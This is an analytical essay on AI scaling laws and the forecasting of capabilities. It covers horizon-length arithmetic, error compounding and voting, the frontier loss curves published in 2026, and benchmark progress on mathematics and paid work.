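The model assumes that both developers are training systems to predict the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to systems that learn from reinforcement or from data they generate, since these can acquire skills the text doesn't contain. They also make an exception for competitive settings, where a small difference in skill can decide who wins.

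A more basic problem is that they subtract one loss from the other. If we divide instead, the leader's advantage never stops growing, as the last column shows. Even the shrinking difference is easy to detect. By their formula, an ideal observer needs only 13 tokens of text in year 3, 30 in year 10 and 79 in year 15 to tell which model is better with a 5% chance of error, although a human reader would need more.

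The relevant comparison depends on the task. For tasks that need several correct answers in a row, Gundlach and colleagues raise the benchmark score to the power of the number of answers, and find that the leader's advantage lasts longer. But they test at most five answers, and their fitted curve levels off at 80%, so no model could complete more than 0.8^5, or 33%, of the five-answer tasks. Compounding has its largest effects when accuracy is close to 100%, a level their curve never reaches.

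### How small gains compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the horizon length, the number of steps a model can complete without error with a given probability s:

1. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and can't repair a mistake.
2. It then completes H steps without error with probability p^H.
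3. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H = ln(s)/ln(p).

At even odds, this is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

| Step accuracy | Steps at even odds | Steps with 80% success | Steps with 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

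Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times as long. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to have nearly stopped. The effect is much weaker at low accuracy, where going from 50% to 80% only increases the horizon from one step to three.

This reverses the forecast for meek models if errors per step are proportional to the loss above the floor. The leader could then do jobs 7 times as long as the meek model's in year 10 and 19 times as long in year 15. That assumption would fail if most of the remaining loss came from unfamiliar names and words.

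### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested models on long tasks that need no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a value between -99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion.

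All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the larger models lasted for more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first. The models could easily look up values or add pairs of numbers when tested on each separately, so the difficulty lay mainly in keeping track of the total while doing both.

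The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To investigate, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers. When all of these answers were correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. As more of them were made wrong, both large and small models became less accurate at that turn. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the style it already has, so they tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

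Reasoning before each answer removed this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned first were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Telling models to check their previous answers worked less well. It helped Gemma3 at first, but the checking filled the context window, and the model's accuracy later collapsed.

In another test, models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. None of the models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters, could handle more than six words without reasoning. The table shows how many words the leading reasoning models of 2025 could handle with at least 80% accuracy, and the implied error rate per step if errors are independent.

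| Model | Steps | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5's horizon was 18 times as long as Gemini's, but on single steps GPT-5 would have scored about 99.99% and Gemini about 99.8%. The task is artificial, and a short program would do it perfectly. In real jobs, a model also has to decide what the steps are, and some mistakes can be undone. Sinha and colleagues present success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long jobs.

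### What compounding leaves unchanged

Compounding makes the horizon inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so the two scale with exponents of the same size. If the error rate falls as P^-0.2, where P is the amount of training data, the horizon grows as P^0.2, and doubling it takes 2^5 = 32 times the data.

| Data | Step accuracy | Steps at even odds | Extra steps per added unit of data |
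|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 69 | |
| 32 | 99.5% | 138 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 99.75% | 277 | 0.14 |
| 32,768 | 99.875% | 554 | 0.009 |

As accuracy approaches 100% in ever smaller increments, the horizon grows without limit. But returns per unit of data still diminish, because each added unit extends the horizon by fewer steps than the one before, as the last column shows.

A heavy tail in the data can produce exactly this exponent. The post *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* treats a long task as a random selection of subtasks, and the error rate as the share of subtasks that an AI agent can't do. If agents learned subtasks as Hutter's memoriser learns items, that share would fall as P^(-a/(1+a)), which is P^-0.2 when a = 0.25. A heavier tail would then make the horizon grow more slowly.

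For the horizon to grow exponentially over time, P has to grow exponentially too, or developers have to use it exponentially more efficiently. The post suggests that the inputs to training may be growing about tenfold a year, but that this could fall to fourfold, and later to 1.5-fold, once developers have bought most of the available computing hardware. With an exponent of 0.2, the horizon would double every 1.5 years at the first rate, 2.5 years at the second and 8.5 years at the third.

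Measured horizons have grown faster than this, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With an exponent of 0.2, each doubling would take 32 times the resources, so resources would have to grow about 380-fold a year. Ord estimates that effective compute, which includes better algorithms, grows only 12-fold a year. At that rate, the exponent would have to be about 0.48 to produce the measured doubling time, well above Liu and Gore's 1/6 for loss against compute. So the fall in loss, even with compounding, probably explains only part of the growth in horizons. Training models to reason and to act as agents may explain some of the rest.

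Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested whether the horizon follows a power law in compute. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share their training methods. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the relation was roughly a straight line over about four powers of ten, with similar slopes in both families. It levelled off somewhat for the largest models, but less so after they corrected for models that had too little data for their size. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the horizons were mostly inferred from benchmark scores.

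If the power law holds, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. In an illustration based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, the date when AI can complete a one-month task with a 50% success rate slips from 2029 to 2033. The calculation assumes that computing power for experiments, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. It would therefore be too pessimistic if AI systems greatly sped up research using existing computers.

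### Does the error rate stay constant?

The horizon formula assumes that a model is as likely to fail on the last step as on the first. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same assumption to agents' results on software and research tasks, measuring length by how long a person would need. Under this assumption, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The length it can manage with 99% reliability is about 1/70 of its half-life.

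The curve fitted reasonably well, but Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success is 0.5^(r^k), where r is the task's length divided by the length at which the chance of success is 50%. A constant error rate corresponds to k = 1, and a k below 1 means failures become less frequent as the task goes on. Hamilton found k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

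| Task length relative to the horizon | Constant error rate | AI agents, k = 0.6 | People, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/70 | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 1/3 | 79% | 70% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With k = 0.6, an agent is better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse at short ones. Its 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of its 50% horizon. Another curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The compounding argument doesn't depend on how long they are, because k hardly changed as models improved, so horizons at every level of reliability grew by about the same factor.

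A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that agents become more reliable during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step and the other half 1 in 10. An agent would complete 67% of the 10-step tasks. If every task had the same constant error rate, that would imply about 2% success on 100-step tasks. The agent would instead complete 45% of them, because it would still succeed at most of the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual success curves are compatible with an error rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task.

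Zhao then tested two open models on chains of simple arithmetic where each step needed the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in only 573. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, had a larger drop on tasks of 48 and 96 steps.

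So a longer task can be harder from the start, which the horizon formula doesn't account for. When Qwen3-8B received the correct result of step 24 and did the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of a short task.

### Catching errors

The horizon formula also assumes that every error ends the task. If an agent notices and fixes 90% of its errors, only a tenth of them end the task, and its horizon becomes ten times as long. With an exponent of 0.2, getting the same gain from training data alone would take 100,000 times as much data.

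In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this much further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a language model for one move at a time, showing it only what it needed for that move. They sampled answers until one led every other by a set number of votes, and discarded answers with warning signs such as a faulty format. The system made every move correctly.

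If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and always the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1/(1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)

For p above 1/2, the chance of a wrong move falls exponentially with k. At p = 99%, a model that samples once per move would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes (k = 3) gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four gives 99%, using about four samples per move. Without voting, a 50% chance would require an error rate about 15,000 times lower. At an exponent of 0.2, that would take nearly 10^21 times the data.

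This shows that reliability over long tasks need not come from lower loss. But the method works only if someone divides the task into small steps in advance and the right answer to each step is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, more votes make it more certain to win. Voting also helps less than the formula suggests when samples share a cause of error. When Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on the running sum, with the model's earlier answers still in its context, it helped only slightly.

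### Power laws over repeated attempts

In mathematics and programming, a checker can often recognise a correct answer, so a system can keep trying until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1-p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Yet when researchers plotted the average failure rate over many problems, it followed a power law.

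Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of difficulty. Some problems have such a small p that they remain unsolved after thousands of attempts, and these come to dominate the average. The shortcut from the counting theories gives the exponent:

1. After k attempts, the system has solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it.
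2. Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b-1). The share with p below 1/k is then proportional to k^-b.
3. So the unsolved share falls as k^-b, and a smaller b means slower progress.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the density has this shape near zero. They checked the explanation with the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. Success on each problem approached 100% exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law whose exponent agreed with the spread of success rates.

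The table compares two invented sets of problems. Every problem in the first set has p = 1%. The second set has b = 0.2, so its average p is 17%, but a tenth of its problems have p below 1 in 100,000.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, all equally hard | Unsolved, heavy tail of hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 83% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 15% |

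The second set looks easier at first, but eventually each halving of the unsolved share takes 32 times as many attempts. These diminishing returns are as severe as those in the learning curves with an exponent of 0.2. A heavy tail does cause them here, but the tail is in how difficult the problems are for a particular model, not in the frequencies of its training data. Replacing the problems could change the exponent even if the model and its data stayed the same.

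Training can also raise a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt, which repetition can't do. If a better model is ten times as likely to solve each of the hard problems, it needs only a tenth as many attempts to solve the same share of them.

Researchers can also use the spread of success rates to forecast how much repeated attempts will help. In tests on artificial data, this method took 100 to 10,000 times less computation than Schaeffer and colleagues needed to get an equally accurate exponent by fitting a line to the average. The forecast depends on an assumption about the hardest problems. If a model fails a problem 10,000 times in a row, its chance of success could be one in a million or zero, and more attempts would eventually work only in the first case.

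## The record of frontier models from 2022 to 2026

For most of this period, outsiders could see the benchmark scores of frontier models but not their losses, which companies kept private. OpenAI and Anthropic then published loss curves within two weeks of each other in late 2026. The curves show that loss was still falling, and at OpenAI much faster than before. They are less useful for testing a power law, because they plot loss against dates rather than data or compute.

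### The published loss curves

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's curve on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from learning to predict text, and that companies should therefore compare their losses and use them to set shared safety standards. The figures are for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Each model predicted the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code.

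The table gives the main figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that gave every correct token the probability in the last column would have the loss shown in that row.

| Model or level | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
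| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

A model that can produce new mathematics gives the actual text only ten percentage points more probability per token than GPT-3.5 does. Over 100 tokens, though, it gives the whole passage about 10 billion times as much probability.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 released models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio could be from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

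A straight line fits the earlier years badly. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the fitted line falls in three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Of the models in between, only GPT-4.5, which was larger, did clearly better. OpenAI's curve therefore has an early drop, a long flat stretch and then a steep fall that covers only about nine months.

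Anthropic replied on December 4 with Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than for OpenAI's models, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different test data, so we can compare the shapes of the curves but not their values.

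*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes that loss was not stalling at either company in 2026. But anyone who had seen OpenAI's curve at the end of 2025 could reasonably have thought it was, and the disappointed press reports about Orion date from that flat period. A few flat years were a poor guide to the next one, and a few months of rapid improvement may also be a poor guide to what follows.

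### Why dates cannot test a law about resources

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, a power law predicts that the reducible loss will shrink by a constant proportion each year, so each year's fall will be smaller than the last. OpenAI's curve steepened in 2026. This would contradict the power law only if effective compute had been growing steadily, and OpenAI has not published how much it used.

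The loss floor on OpenAI's code is also unknown, and it makes a large difference to the compute required. The table uses hypothetical floors to show how much effective compute would have to grow in a year to produce each of METR's two rates, starting from a loss of 0.9 and using Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/6.

| Loss floor | Growth needed for a fall of 0.022 | Growth needed for a fall of 0.156 |
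|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 9.4 times |
| 0.6 | 1.6 times | 82 times |

Ord estimated that effective compute grew 12-fold a year. The 13 data points are compatible with a floor near 0.4 or a floor of 0.6. If the floor is near 0.4, the steep fall of 2026 is about what we should expect, but the flat years before it are puzzling. If the floor is 0.6, something exceptional happened in 2026.

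Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. That would help, but algorithms and data changed along with compute, and the effects are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If a company adopts the technique and then scales up, part of the gain comes from the technique and the scaling together.

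Davidson's remedy is to train a small version of each new model. Suppose a company used 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and would have needed 10^26 to match the 2026 model with its old algorithms. The new algorithms then look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used them to train a smaller model with only 10^25 operations, the old algorithms might need just 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a gain of 2.5 times. Training models with the same algorithms and different amounts of compute would also show whether loss still follows a power law in compute, and with what exponent.

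### Explanations of the 2026 acceleration

The fall may be partly an artefact of measurement, as Ord has suggested. One reason is that the test data are code. Companies have been training on more and more code, so a newer model could predict code much better without being much better at predicting text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

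In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov compared losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection for the base models of 19 open reasoning models. The three losses were strongly correlated, and which one he used hardly affected the results. This weakens Ord's objection, but none of the 19 was an OpenAI base model from the steep part of the curve.

The flat part may understate real progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted that code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. The later acceleration would then look sharper than it was. The new tokenizer could not have produced the fall in 2026, two years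 after the change.

A second explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of unused research and compute. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this built up because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, which leaves time for another scale-up before GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to have proved that there was a backlog, but one would also explain why Anthropic's curve is smoother, since a company that had kept improving its base models would have had less unused research and compute.

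Better algorithms and data also contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times, or nearly a doubling every year. They used at most 10^19 operations per model, far below the frontier, and they expect careful selection of data to matter less for large models. They judged the models by benchmark scores because they thought losses on a fixed text could not be compared between models trained on different data. This objection to comparing losses is a stronger form of Ord's worry, and it also applies to OpenAI's curve.

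The last candidate is help from AI. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the previous year. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is below half. Tadepalli models research progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour, progress speeds up by 46%. If the company also doubles its compute for experiments, to keep its more productive researchers supplied, progress doubles. Both estimates are for Anthropic, but the sharper break in loss was at OpenAI.

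If the explanation is a backlog, OpenAI's curve should flatten again in 2027 as the backlog runs out. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the curve could stay steep or get steeper, and Pachocki thinks it's conceivable that many advances in pretraining will come in quick succession as soon as 2027. Nine months of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### When loss and capability part

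Step 3 of the argument needs capability to follow loss, but at OpenAI the two have come apart in both directions.

At first, capability grew with little change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, whose base models had roughly the same loss. The two models scored 127 and 149, apparently on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, which follows training on text. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but left loss almost unchanged.

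Ivanov measured how common this is by predicting the ECI scores of the 19 open models from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (between 35% and 75%) would have happened with no improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

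Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dates the acceleration to 2024. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the data best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the 50% time horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

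The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reward the model.

In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at the trend for each company separately and finds that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, then the method moved it to a faster linear trend, and the frontier as a whole has not been accelerating continuously.

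In 2026, conversely, OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed slope. In a December 5 note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that a model's score depends on how well the model predicts text and how well it uses extra tokens to reason before answering. Models can write as many tokens as they need when tested for either index, while the loss measures only text prediction. OpenAI's progress may have shifted from reasoning with extra tokens to predicting text, with overall progress continuing at the same rate.

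The researchers offer this as a possible explanation, in a format that METR reviews less closely than its reports. A pessimist could read the same facts as diminishing returns, since loss fell much faster but capability did not visibly accelerate. Deciding between the two readings would require comparing old and new base models with the same reinforcement learning and the same token limit.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 60% to the right answer on every yes-or-no question. Its loss is 0.51, and its first choice is always right. A second model assigns 99% to the right answer on nine questions out of ten and 1% on the tenth. Its loss is lower, at 0.47,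 but it gets a tenth of the questions wrong.

### Mathematics and paid work

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year. On the hardest tier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6%.

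Progress on paid work started later and has further to go. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index*, the paper by Mazeika and colleagues that introduced the measure, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

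The two series began at similar scores a year apart, so they don't show that progress on real work is much slower. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model's odds of success (successes per failure) rose about 27-fold in a year. On FrontierMath, they rose at least 770-fold in 22 months, or about 38-fold a year. Neither series appears to have stalled, though the comparison is rough because each has only two points and Epoch AI has revised FrontierMath since 2024.

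The evidence for slower progress on messy work is better when we compare one model with its predecessor. These are OpenAI's own results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
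| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |

On the hardest mathematics problems, Astra had a seventh as many failures as Sol, but it barely improved on design or on DeepSWE. It did slightly worse than Sol on a set of economically valuable tasks, where Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, rated it about 45 Elo points lower. At that rating, it would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. However, its score for business workflows was more than double Sol's.

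One likely cause is that a program can check a proof or run a test, while a person has to evaluate a design. Work that passes an automatic check can also fall short of what the job requires. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an agent whose code for real software projects often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. The Remote Labor Index scores suggest that agents have improved a great deal since that report.

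Tests that models have nearly solved are of little use for detecting a slowdown. If a model scores 97.6%, its successor can score at most 2.4 points higher, however much better it is. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. The Remote Labor Index can still show whether progress is slowing, because even the best model fails on 59% of the projects in the index.
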